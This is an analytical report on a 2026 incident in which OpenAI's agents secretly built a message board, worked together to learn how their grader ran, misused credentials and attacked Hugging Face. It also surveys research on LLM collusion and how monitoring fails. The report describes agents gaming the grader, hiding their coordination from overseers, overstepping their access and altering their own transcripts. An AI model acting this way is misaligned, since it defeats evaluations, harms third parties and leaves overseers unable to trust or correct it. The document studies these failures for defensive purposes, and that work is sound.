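|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 board entries, then about 285 transcripts and 1.2 million entries | A first account, without confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 transcripts and 1.2 million entries | Decoded files, estimated times, and evidence that most of the relevant activity was missing |
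| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | The writers of nearly all messages, and histories of the agents' joint projects |

OpenAI had selected the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third visit, it used a simpler rule and collected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's location and the two letters agents used to begin their messages. This search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had.

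The investigators asked for a broader set of data on 3 August. OpenAI first chose to continue with the existing data because collecting more would take a long time. It decided to collect more after a test showed how much was missing.

### Linking messages to runs

The investigators checked for missing transcripts by comparing the transcripts they had with the board, which was a separate record. They drew messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. If they could not find that action, the transcript containing it was probably missing.

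On the second visit, their sample included 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, and they found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found the writers of six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated the true share at roughly 30%.

With the larger set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to an exact action and another six to a likely agent or its script. METR concludes that the agents in its dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity. That conclusion is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, since one untraced message in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 94.5%. But the improvement from the second visit is far too large to be due to chance.

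### Rebuilding the times

To establish who had influenced whom, the team also had to put actions from separate runs in order. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. However, agents often saw the time while working, for example when they asked the computer for the date. The investigators used these sightings to estimate the times in between:

t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) · (k − k₁) / (k₂ − k₁)

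Here k is the position of an action in the transcript, and k₁ and k₂ are the positions where the agent saw the times t₁ and t₂. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 200 and 10:30 at step 260, the formula gives a time of 10:10 for step 220.

To check their time estimates, the investigators repeatedly hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours and measured the error. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so this check gives little evidence of how accurate the estimates are over long stretches without one. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates for those were within a few minutes.

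### Sorting the messages

About 87% of the board's 1.2 million entries were fragments of files that agents had split to fit the board's length limit, so counting entries greatly overstates how much the agents wrote to one another. The investigators identified 5,855 files among the fragments and could decode 4,489 of them.

They sorted the other entries with regular expressions based on the agents' own conventions, such as starting a question with "ASK" or a request to wait with "HOLD". The table covers 7 to 13 July.

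| Type of entry | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information or ideas | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions or requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination, such as "hold" or "go" | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 | 4% |

These add up to about 70,300, but METR elsewhere counts about 63,000 separate messages that were not files and does not explain the difference. The shares are also approximate because language models wrote most of the search patterns.

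A label such as "ASK" does not show what a message is about, and many messages were hard to understand out of context. The team therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol pick out the most important messages that each agent wrote or read, and summarise them using the surrounding transcript. Another model then sorted them into 56 subjects. The process produced about 110,000 apparent messages, more than the board contained, partly because it included failed attempts to post. The results are better for tracking how the agents' attention shifted than for counting messages.

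### What a view across runs revealed

The investigators first thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often on the board, was a stage in a joint project. Once they could match messages to writers, they learned that it was part of the names of two agents with the same task. The first agent had started the board. The second arrived about ten hours later with a much larger budget, received a file of notes from the first, and began assigning work.

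METR estimates that this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator, sometimes through other agents. Such an agent's transcript might show only a request from an unfamiliar name.

The combined record also showed that projects continued after individual agents had stopped. One agent proposed a way to learn how the grader worked, and several agents near the end of their budgets tried it on 9 July. Interest then faded until the coordinator appointed new agents to lead the work and told them to recruit volunteers. On 11 July one volunteer, with help from about six others, obtained part of the command that ran the grader. Each transcript contained only one agent's part in the project.

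Investigators also traced what agents had read, which helped them distinguish copying from independent invention, a difficult task when many agents share one policy. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, created its own because the main list had become too crowded. The earliest clear case of copying came several hours after that, when an agent inspected another agent's mailbox and decided to adopt "this new convention". If the investigators had looked only at the board, they could have mistaken the three mailboxes for one idea spreading.

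At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. A single transcript may end abruptly because the agent used up its budget, but so many ending together suggests that something outside the agents stopped them. METR does not know what it was. All 11 agents METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped by early that day, before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

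The investigators found that, of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly. They also used GPT-5.6 Sol to tag the reasons that 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour gave in their chains of thought. The tags showed an interest in the grader in 97 cases and in task solutions or other agents' records in 89. The main motive was tagged as the grader for about 60 agents and as solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these tags carefully, and the two motives often overlapped.

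Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the investigators' post on the forum LessWrong, debated the value of single transcripts. One argued that a competent monitor reading almost any of these transcripts should have reported cheating, an unauthorised message board and an attack on another company. Another agreed that monitoring would have caught this incident, but worried that future agents might divide the work so that no single transcript looked alarming. One transcript from the July agents could have been enough to stop the run, though not to show how the group was organised.

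### Language models as investigators

The models produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check. One model left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. According to *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, wrote that the analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

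GPT-5.6 Sol had also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. As an analyst, it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of the model, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

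In a post reproduced by the newsletter The Code, Greenblatt wrote that the team had no strong reason to expect its AI tools to sabotage the investigation. METR accepts that it might not have noticed such sabotage. A model from another developer would have been a useful check. A reader on LessWrong asked whether the team could have used one, but METR does not discuss this in its report.

The investigators ran 12 searches across all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour. One search missed several cases they already knew about, including one involving the agent that had started the board, so low counts need particular caution. For example, a search for agents that considered alerting a human found only three to six real examples, but it may have missed others. None of the agents it found went on to alert a human.

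The team read many board messages and some parts of the transcripts directly. This helped them catch mistakes in the models' findings, but it was less helpful for catching what the models had overlooked, because the models had chosen most of the passages.

AI models helped the investigators produce a detailed account in six days, which METR says would have been completely infeasible without the models. The strongest parts of the account are those the team could check against a second record. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) is therefore too harsh in treating the investigation as a failed test of the idea that people can use AI to counter rogue AI.

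### Missing records and excluded questions

The transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some ended early, and others lost stretches when an agent's virtual computer reset to an earlier state. Agents had also altered parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, so the investigators needed independent records to check them against.

OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through Artifactory. Agents also exchanged files on outside services, and the board's records do not include those exchanges. The dataset covers only agents that interacted with the board, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI launched, so it cannot show why most agents never joined.

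Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, but the team saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt, in which an agent found an existing board. The investigation did not cover the boards that appeared during training in May, OpenAI's safeguards, its response, or the agents' later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems.

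OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from chains of thought to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and withheld details of how it had trained and used Internal Model 1, the main model involved. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

### Whether the investigation was independent

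Kahn asks why OpenAI gave the investigators so little time, such a narrow scope and no access to the main model, and why it had not preserved about 10% of the logs. He cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who compared the arrangement to an aircraft manufacturer limiting the investigation of a crash.

One LessWrong commenter argued that the report was not independent at all, because OpenAI could edit it and refuse to work with the investigators again. METR partly concedes the point. It depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It says these concerns affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, but that it stands by its substantive claims.

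The findings are unflattering to OpenAI, and the company supplied the data that exposed the gaps in its first dataset. OpenAI's influence is clearer in the choice of questions. None of the seven questions covered why staff let the evaluation continue after discovering a message board in June, or whether the company's monitoring was adequate.

Another commenter thought the team should have withdrawn once it learned that the agents' coordination began before the period it could study. But root causes were outside the agreed scope, and withdrawing would have left the public with only OpenAI's account. OpenAI says it prepared that account with advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike. The investigators did not see it before publication and could not verify it.

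Two policy experts, Arnold and Llerena, want to remove the need for a company's consent. In comments reported by Common Dreams, they call for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside specialists such as METR.

### METR's proposals for future investigations

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR set out what a thorough investigation would require. It wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The table compares the access METR proposed, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with the access the August team had.

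| Proposed access | August investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only, not Internal Model 1 |
| Complete transcripts or the original environments | Nearly complete transcripts for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | Outside the scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data, to find the cause | Outside the scope |

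Such an investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts first. The August investigation was of this narrower kind.

The hardest gap to fill comes from the lack of access to Internal Model 1. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and even its own researchers could not use it. This was a reasonable security precaution, but it prevented anyone from testing whether the model would look for other agents again in a new environment.

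In October, METR called on developers to treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

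## Why logs, environment checks and pilot runs missed these behaviours

Most of the experimenters in these cases kept detailed records, and several had written the environment themselves, but they could not tell from this alone what their agents were doing.

| Experiment | What experimenters planned | What happened | Check that was not enough | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | Hiding and chasing with boxes and ramps | Seekers rode on boxes | Knowledge of the rules; the reward curve | Watching games late in training |
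| Pricing | Each seller maximises its own profit | Sellers kept prices high by punishing cuts | Records of prices and profits | Forcing one seller to cut its price |
| Games with messages | Agents inform each other | Receivers ignored the messages | Message logs | Changing the messages |
| Picture game | Symbols stand for objects | The code also worked on random noise | Game score | Testing on noise |
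| Hanabi | Agents learn to cooperate | Agents used private codes | Score with the usual partner | Pairing agents from separate runs |
| StarCraft | Agents respond to one another | Teams could win with memorised moves | Win rate; knowledge of the maps | Hiding what agents observe |
| Diplomacy | Agents negotiate for territory | An agent duplicated messages and diary entries | Total reward | Automatic labelling, then reading by hand |
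| OpenAI, 2026 | Agents work in isolation | Agents built a message board | Tests of the sandbox; security alerts | A later alert, then a search of transcripts |

The economists in the pricing experiment found collusion because they were looking for it, but they could not have established it from price records alone. None of these experimenters described a pilot run that wrongly suggested there was no problem. The argument against relying on pilots is based mostly on probability and on how late some behaviours appear.

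### What averages and separate records leave out

A rare event hardly moves a reward curve. Suppose 20,000 agents each earn 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each has a 50% chance of success. If 20 of them all succeed by copying answers from one another, the expected average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.5005. Chance alone typically moves the average across 20,000 agents by about 0.0035, seven times as much.

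Researchers who look only at averages can also miss common behaviour. StarCraft teams that replayed memorised moves had high win rates. A team's score also does not show whether one member is idle. Grupen found such "lazy agents" by changing what an agent had inferred about itself and measuring the effect.

Experimenters usually keep a separate record for each agent or episode, which makes sense if the episodes are separate. But two agents' records can look the same whether or not the agents respond to each other. Suppose two sellers each raise their price in half of all periods. Their choices match half the time if they act independently, and every time if one always follows the other's plan. Each seller's own record shows the same 50% in both cases, so an investigator has to compare the two records period by period to tell the cases apart. This is easy with two sellers, but 20,000 agents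 form about 200 million pairs.

OpenAI's transcripts had the same limitation. An agent's transcript could show that it had left a note, but not that others later found it.

Even complete records help only if someone knows what to look for. Yan and colleagues had no obvious reason to check the Diplomacy agent's diary, and OpenAI searched its old episodes for unauthorised communication only after the July incident.

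### Comparing what agents write with what they do

An experimenter who reads agents' messages for signs of collusion has to separate it from ordinary teamwork. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, do this by comparison with a control condition. Several language-model agents share a task, such as dividing up software work or scheduling hospital patients. A subgroup colludes if its coordination lowers the team's result by at least some amount Δ:

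F(x\*) − F(x̃) ≥ Δ

Here F is the team's total reward, x̃ is the set of choices the agents made, and x\* is the set they would have made without collusion. In theory x\* is the best possible outcome, but in practice the researchers use the result of running the same task without the suspected cause of collusion.

For their main experiment, the researchers replaced the team's loss with a measure of who benefits. An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The pair's advantage is the others' average regret minus the pair's own. If the pair could have earned 1 point more per agent and the others 3 points more, the advantage is 2. Some pairs have an advantage just because the available tasks suit them, so the researchers subtracted the advantage the same pair had in the control condition.

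In the control condition, all the agents used one public channel. In the test condition, two agents chosen at random also had a private channel, which their instructions described neutrally. A third condition added an instruction to maximise the pair's joint reward. A separate judge model read the messages and rated the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. The table lists how many of the 19 models showed each sign.

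| | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Pair's advantage rose | 11 | 15 |
| Judge's rating rose by at least 1 | 2 | 15 |

With only a private channel, many more models appeared to collude in their actions than the judge detected in their messages. Nakamura and colleagues call this hidden collusion. But any gain in advantage, however small, counted as collusion in actions, while the judge's rating had to rise by a full point to count as collusion in messages. If the private channel had no effect on actions, about half of the 19 models would still show some gain by chance, and 11 or more would do so in about one experiment in three.

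The averages across all models show the opposite pattern. The judge's rating rose by 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71), so messages clearly changed. The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no gain. In their appendix, the researchers therefore describe the behaviour as mainly attempted collusion, which appears in messages without reliably affecting actions.

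Some of this behaviour may not fit even that label. In one private message, an agent named the task it wanted and suggested that the two agents avoid duplicating work, as a good teammate would. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to talk.

GPT-4.1 mini was the one model whose results would worry someone who relies on messages. In a larger test of 50 random starting points, its pairs gained 2.18 points of advantage (interval 0.07 to 4.30), while the judge's rating rose by only 0.13. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because they picked the model for its high score in the first test.

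Ratings also depend on who reads the transcripts and what they are asked. A smaller judge model gave lower ratings. Three people who read the same 36 transcripts agreed fairly well on whether collusion had occurred (0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but less on whether agents had tried or planned to persuade, deceive or manipulate others elsewhere (0.51).

The action-based measure is also limited in a case like OpenAI's. The researchers who used it knew which two agents shared the private channel, so they knew whose advantage to calculate. Nobody at OpenAI had a list of suspected partners, and the agents were not supposed to have partners.

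### What environment inspection leaves out

Inspectors usually start with the actions, rules and reward that the designers specified. Unintended behaviours often arise from combinations that nobody specified. Box surfing, for example, combined grabbing a box with standing on it. An environment with 30 rules has 435 possible pairs of rules and 4,060 possible sets of three, and an inspector who approves each rule separately checks none of these combinations.

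OpenAI also says that agents can combine security weaknesses and permissions into routes that people may miss when they assess each weakness or permission separately. The company's sandbox tests did not prevent agents from meeting on the shared package server, where they could tell that others were present without needing a note. According to METR, some agents that were looking for a way to cheat saw from the server's store of recent downloads which packages other agents had fetched. Downloading a package was permitted, but it left a trace that other agents could read.

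An inspection can also go out of date. OpenAI notes that several apparently unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can together create a gap in a system. An inspection done before the first change could not have found that gap.

Experimenters may also check that a correct solution earns reward but not that one exists, as OpenAI's impossible tasks showed. OpenAI found that agents were especially likely to probe their surroundings when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. A task that passes inspection can still become impossible if a tool fails during the run.

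These limits do not explain every case. An inspector could have questioned the message bonus in Diplomacy, the fixed starting positions in StarCraft and the shared login at OpenAI, although box surfing was much harder to foresee.

### Rare behaviour and small pilots

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

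Suppose one agent in 1,000 leaves a note for others on a shared server. In a pilot of 20 runs, the chance of seeing at least one agent leave a note is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. The chance of seeing two or more is about 0.02%.

For behaviour that takes two agents, the number of pairs matters as well. Among n runs there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, and both members of a pair are note-writers with probability p². The expected number of pairs of writers is therefore

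n(n − 1)/2 · p².

| Runs | At least one writer | At least two writers | Expected writers | Expected pairs of writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 80% | 3 | 4.5 |
| 20,000 | Almost certain | Almost certain | 20 | 200 |

From the smallest experiment to the largest, the number of writers grows a thousandfold and the number of pairs of writers grows about a millionfold. An interaction that is very unlikely in the pilot therefore becomes almost certain in the full run, even though each agent behaves exactly as before. The pair count also excludes agents that only read notes.

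A pilot that shows no unintended behaviour therefore rules out very little. Even if 14% of agents left notes, a pilot of 20 runs would have about a 5% chance of containing none. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, an experimenter needs about 3,000 runs, which is too many for a pilot.

All these figures assume that every run has the same chance of producing a note and that no run affects another. Neither assumption is likely to hold in practice. Suppose that one task in 200 is impossible, that 20% of the agents given an impossible task leave a note, and that no other agents do. The overall rate is still 0.001. But if the pilot consists of 20 attempts at a single task chosen at random, the chance of seeing a note falls from 2% to about 0.5%, because the task will probably be solvable. If the task is impossible, several agents will probably leave notes,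 so the chance of seeing two or more notes rises from 0.02% to almost 0.5%. An experimenter who wants to find out whether notes occur therefore learns more from 20 different tasks than from 20 attempts at one.

The second assumption fails once agents can read what others have left. Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched in July 2026, one started the main message board, and more than 50 had joined it within a few hours. If there were 20,000 agents in total, a random sample of 20 would have had a 0.1% chance of including the one that started the board. Without that agent, the sampled agents would have had no board to join. The true chance that an agent starts a board is probably higher than one in 20,000, since no agent needs to start a second one, but the number who join is a poor guide to how many would start one.

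More pilot runs also do not help if the pilot differs from the full experiment in a way that affects the agents' behaviour. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered language models a secret tool before or during a four-player game. The tool was either a private message channel with a partner or a strategic hint shared with that partner. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players, and a model could refuse it without penalty. Ten of 12 models accepted each tool at least 98% of the time.

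The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused all 100 offers of each tool. By the formula above, 100 refusals in a row would be unlikely if a model accepted more than about 3% of such offers. The researchers then offered the same tools in neutral words that didn't mention the unfairness. Claude accepted the private channel every time and the hint 49% of the time. Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time. The 3% limit held only for the original wording.

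Zeng and Rudzicz count refusal as the right response under both descriptions. That is debatable, because the harmless description may not reveal that the tool gives the model an unfair advantage. Either way, the result matters for planning a pilot, because agents in a full run may come across an opportunity without the warning that came with it in the test.

### Behaviour that needs a long interaction

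The formula for pilots doesn't help when a behaviour has no chance of occurring at the start but becomes more likely with experience. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied such a case, using a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang had devised earlier the same year. Two language-model agents work together for ten episodes and remember the earlier ones. In each episode, each agent solves its own task and then judges whether the other's answer is correct.

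The rule requires an agent to receive the complete log of how its partner did the work before accepting it. A typical log has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but each agent can send only five messages of 200 characters, or 1,000 in total. The complete log never arrives, so under the rule the agent can only reject the work.

After each episode, an agent earns 10 points if its verdict matched the truth. The partner's work is correct about 87% of the time, so the expected rewards from a verdict are

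accept: 0.87 × 10 = 8.7

reject: 0.13 × 10 = 1.3

An agent that follows the rule usually learns afterwards that it was wrong to reject. In one run, an agent concluded in its private notes, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". It then accepted its partner's unchecked work and received feedback that this was correct.

Luo and colleagues count an episode as collusive when both agents accept without the log. They ran ten pairs of agents, all based on the model Qwen3.6-27B, and published the outcome of every episode.

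| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collusive pairs, out of 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the first episode, no agent accepted unchecked work. Each pair's first collusive episode came between the second and the sixth, and after the sixth, 39 of the 40 remaining episodes were collusive. A pilot of three episodes per pair would have found collusion in three of the ten pairs, and a pilot of six would have found it in all ten. Sixty one-episode pilots would probably have found nothing, although they use as many episodes as ten six-episode pilots.

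The agents started accepting unchecked work because contradictory feedback built up in their memory. After one rejection was marked wrong in the feedback, an agent had a 30% chance of accepting unchecked work the next time, rising to 83% after three. An inspector who looked at each part of the game separately could have approved them all, since requiring evidence, limiting message length and rewarding accurate verdicts each seem sensible. Together they penalise agents for following the rule, and the penalty grows the better the partner is at its work.

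"Collusion" may be too strong a word for what happened. Luo and colleagues also paired ordinary agents with agents they had trained to follow the rule. These partners rarely accepted unchecked work, but the ordinary agents still did so in 69.0% of their verdicts, close to the 72.5% they reached with one another. The two agents in an ordinary pair seem to have learned this behaviour separately, so a long test of one agent with a scripted partner might also have revealed the problem.

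Ten pairs of one model is a small sample, but the earlier study found the same behaviour in 93.6% of interactions across ten models. To remove it, Luo and colleagues rewarded agents for basing verdicts on evidence, which cut the share of collusive episodes from 65% to 1%. Each training interaction lasted six episodes, because shorter ones would often have ended before the agents colluded.

### Signs that people saw and did not act on

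OpenAI staff saw the message board in late May and again on 27 June, so better logs would not have been enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced the June alert to agents using the board to move through the network. That description is accurate, but it treats the board as a security problem. Someone who thinks of the board as a route through a network will ask which systems it leads to, rather than who is reading it, what they are telling one another and whether the evaluation results still mean anything, as they would if they thought of it as a means of communication.

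A sign is useful only if somebody notices it, understands it and tells a person who can stop the run. The late May observation and the June alert both failed after somebody had noticed something. As an invented example, if the chances of the three steps are 80%, 50% and 50%, a sign leads to action 20% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). Noticing every sign would raise this only to 25%, whereas reporting every understood sign to the right person would raise it to 40%.

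Researchers can also misinterpret behaviour they see in a small experiment. The hide-and-seek team thought ramp defence was the final stage, and the crewmates' silence in the *Among Us* experiment could have been mistaken for a breakdown in communication. In both cases the behaviour was visible on screen, so recording more of it would not have helped.

### Hindsight and selection

These failures are easier to see afterwards. Anyone who knows that agents attacked Hugging Face in July will read an odd file from May as the beginning of the attack. Staff at the time did not know which odd events would matter, and in a large run most alarms may be false. Suppose a monitor flags 99% of the agents that are secretly communicating and 1% of those that are not. If 20 out of 20,000 agents are communicating, the monitor raises about 20 correct alarms and 200 false ones. A responder who dismisses every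 alarm without investigating will be right about 10 times out of 11.

This is a fair defence of someone who ignored a single strange file, but it is weaker for the decision on 27 June, because the responders had already investigated that alert and found the message board. They knew the alarm was real and only had to judge whether it was serious.

Hindsight also affects claims about what would have worked. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may well be true, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident, and it had tuned the monitors used in its review to the kinds of behaviour involved. It also gives no false-alarm rate, so nobody can tell how much the alert would have stood out from the others that day.

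Selection is a harder problem, because people outside a laboratory hear only about behaviour that somebody discovered and chose to report. For example, agents at each of two laboratories might develop 100 unintended behaviours. At the first, ordinary checks catch 90, which staff fix without publishing anything, and three of the other ten eventually become public. At the second, the checks catch only ten, and three of the other 90 become public. Both laboratories then have a public record of three behaviours, all of which escaped the ordinary checks. Such cases can show how checks fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

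Some evidence suggests that logs, environment checks and pilot runs often catch unintended behaviour. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, and the hide-and-seek team fixed the hiders' endless running early. Researchers rarely write papers about loopholes they closed before the main experiment.

This problem affects some of the evidence less because researchers chose the tasks or models first and then reported every result. Teams that could not see the battlefield won as often as ordinary teams on only four of the 11 StarCraft maps. Nakamura and colleagues also reported the eight models whose pairs gained nothing from a private channel. But researchers often choose games where they expect the usual checks to fail, so these rates do not apply to ordinary training runs.

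Selection can also make the checks look better than they are, because undiscovered failures go unreported. OpenAI's agents crashed a server and misused credentials, and the agents at the UK AI Security Institute sent data out through Tor. Agents that quietly swapped a few answers would have set off none of those alarms and might never have been noticed. Unreported successes have the opposite effect, and the published accounts do not contain the figures needed to tell which effect is larger.

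## Observation practices that catch unintended interaction

Most of the checks that exposed these behaviours were simple, and experimenters can plan them before a run starts. A sensible procedure covers the design of the experiment, the training and the response to anything unexpected. Some of its steps have good evidence and others only indirect evidence, and nobody has yet tested them all together on one training run.

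### Before training

Experimenters should begin by writing down which agents may interact, and through which channels. This takes almost no effort and gives staff a standard for judging odd events. For most of OpenAI's training runs, the rule would be that agents must stay isolated from one another, except on tasks where the company switches on a tool for delegating work. The responders who found a message board on 27 June had to decide for themselves how serious it was. If the evaluation plan had ruled out any exchange of information, they would have known at once that the experiment was no longer working as designed, even if they saw no security risk.

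Standard checklists may not prompt anyone to write such a rule. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) reviewed a guide from OWASP, which publishes software security advice. The guide did not cover agents that develop their own signals to coordinate covertly, and only partly covered agents that approve each other's work for mutual gain.

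The next step is to list every resource that one run can change and another can observe, including caches, file names, directory names and accounts on outside websites. The list needs to be detailed. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, all on a service that an inspector might have listed as one item. The list should also record how long data survives. On 19 July, agents built on a different model found code and key material that previous agents had left in a readable part of the server's cache, and used it to regain administrator access.

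Agents can also affect one another by using up a shared resource. In one experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 per second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests.

A marker test compares the list with the real system:

1. Start two runs, A and B, with the permissions that agents will have, but with a simple script in place of each agent.
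2. In run A, write a different random string to every resource on the list, including in file and directory names.
3. In run B, search for each string.
4. End run A and search again, since a file can outlast the run that wrote it.
5. Delete the strings, and repeat the test whenever the system changes.

Deleting the strings matters because a leftover marker, like the stray files at OpenAI, could start the behaviour it was meant to detect.

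The evidence for the marker test is indirect. OpenAI plans similar checks, using tripwires and automated probes to test regularly whether its controls work, but has not reported results. Its own incident suggests that a marker test could have detected the channels between runs. In May, a string written to the package server in one run would have turned up in another. After the July rebuild, the test would have revealed the new channel if it included directory names, but might have found nothing if it used only ordinary files.

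The test requires only two short runs without learning, but it covers only the channels someone thought to list. A more demanding version would ask a capable model to pass a string from A to B by any route it can find. OpenAI is developing automated attacks of this general kind on its research systems. Such attacks take more resources, and the attacking model must also be contained.

Experimenters should also look for tasks with no honest solution. The best check is to run a known solution and see whether it earns the reward. If they don't have one, they can list the tasks that no model has ever solved, though some of these will just be hard. A task that models solve in 5% of attempts still has an 8% chance of going unsolved in 50 attempts (0.95⁵⁰). Hard tasks help measure the limits of a model's ability, so experimenters may prefer to watch them closely instead of removing them. In the ExploitGym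 evaluation, this would have meant watching the unsolved tasks that dominated the message board.

### Measuring relations as well as reward

Experimenters need to measure how agents treat one another during training. In Gathering, a simple example from DeepMind, two agents collect apples in a grid world for 1,000 steps. Each apple earns 1 point and grows back after a set time. Agents can also fire a beam, and an agent that is hit twice is out of the game for a while. This earns the shooter nothing directly but leaves it alone with the apples.

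Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, counted how often agents fired while both were in play. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples grew back slowly or if a hit removed the rival for a long time. When apples were plentiful, they mostly left each other alone. DeepMind's summary, *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), adds that agents with larger neural networks fired more at every level of scarcity. Reward alone would have been ambiguous, because a low score could mean either that apples were scarce or that agents spent their time fighting.

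Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, proposed four measures for games of this kind. Take an episode with N agents and T steps, in which agent i earns a total reward of Rᵢ:

Efficiency = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / T

Equality = 1 − Σ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N · Σ Rᵢ), where the upper sum covers every ordered pair of agents

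Sustainability = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N, where tᵢ is the average time step at which agent i collects a reward

Peace = N − (total steps that agents spend out of the game) / T

Researchers average efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace over many episodes. Efficiency is the group's reward per step. Equality is 1 if all agents earn the same and falls to 1/N if one of the N agents takes everything. Sustainability is higher when agents are still finding apples late in the episode. Peace is the average number of agents in play.

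The table compares two invented episodes of Gathering, each 1,000 steps long.

| | Peaceful episode | Hostile episode |
|---|---|---|
| Apples for agent 1 | 200 | 300 |
| Apples for agent 2 | 200 | 100 |
| Steps agent 2 spends out of the game | 0 | 500 |
| Average reward per agent | 200 | 200 |
| Efficiency | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.75 |
| Sustainability | 500 | 500 |
| Peace | 2 | 1.5 |

These episodes would look the same on a reward curve. Perolat and colleagues found a similar pattern in a related game, where apples grow back faster near other apples and never return to an area that agents have stripped bare. For about 900 episodes, agents learned to collect apples and stopped using their beams. They then became so good at collecting that they stripped the map, and the group's harvest fell to less than half of what they had collected when moving at random.

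From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered and eventually rose slightly above its original level, but peace fell steadily during the recovery. Agents were shooting one another out of the game, which left fewer of them to harvest and gave the apples time to grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, agents learned much less sustainable policies, which supports this explanation. Someone watching only the reward could have concluded that the agents had learned restraint.

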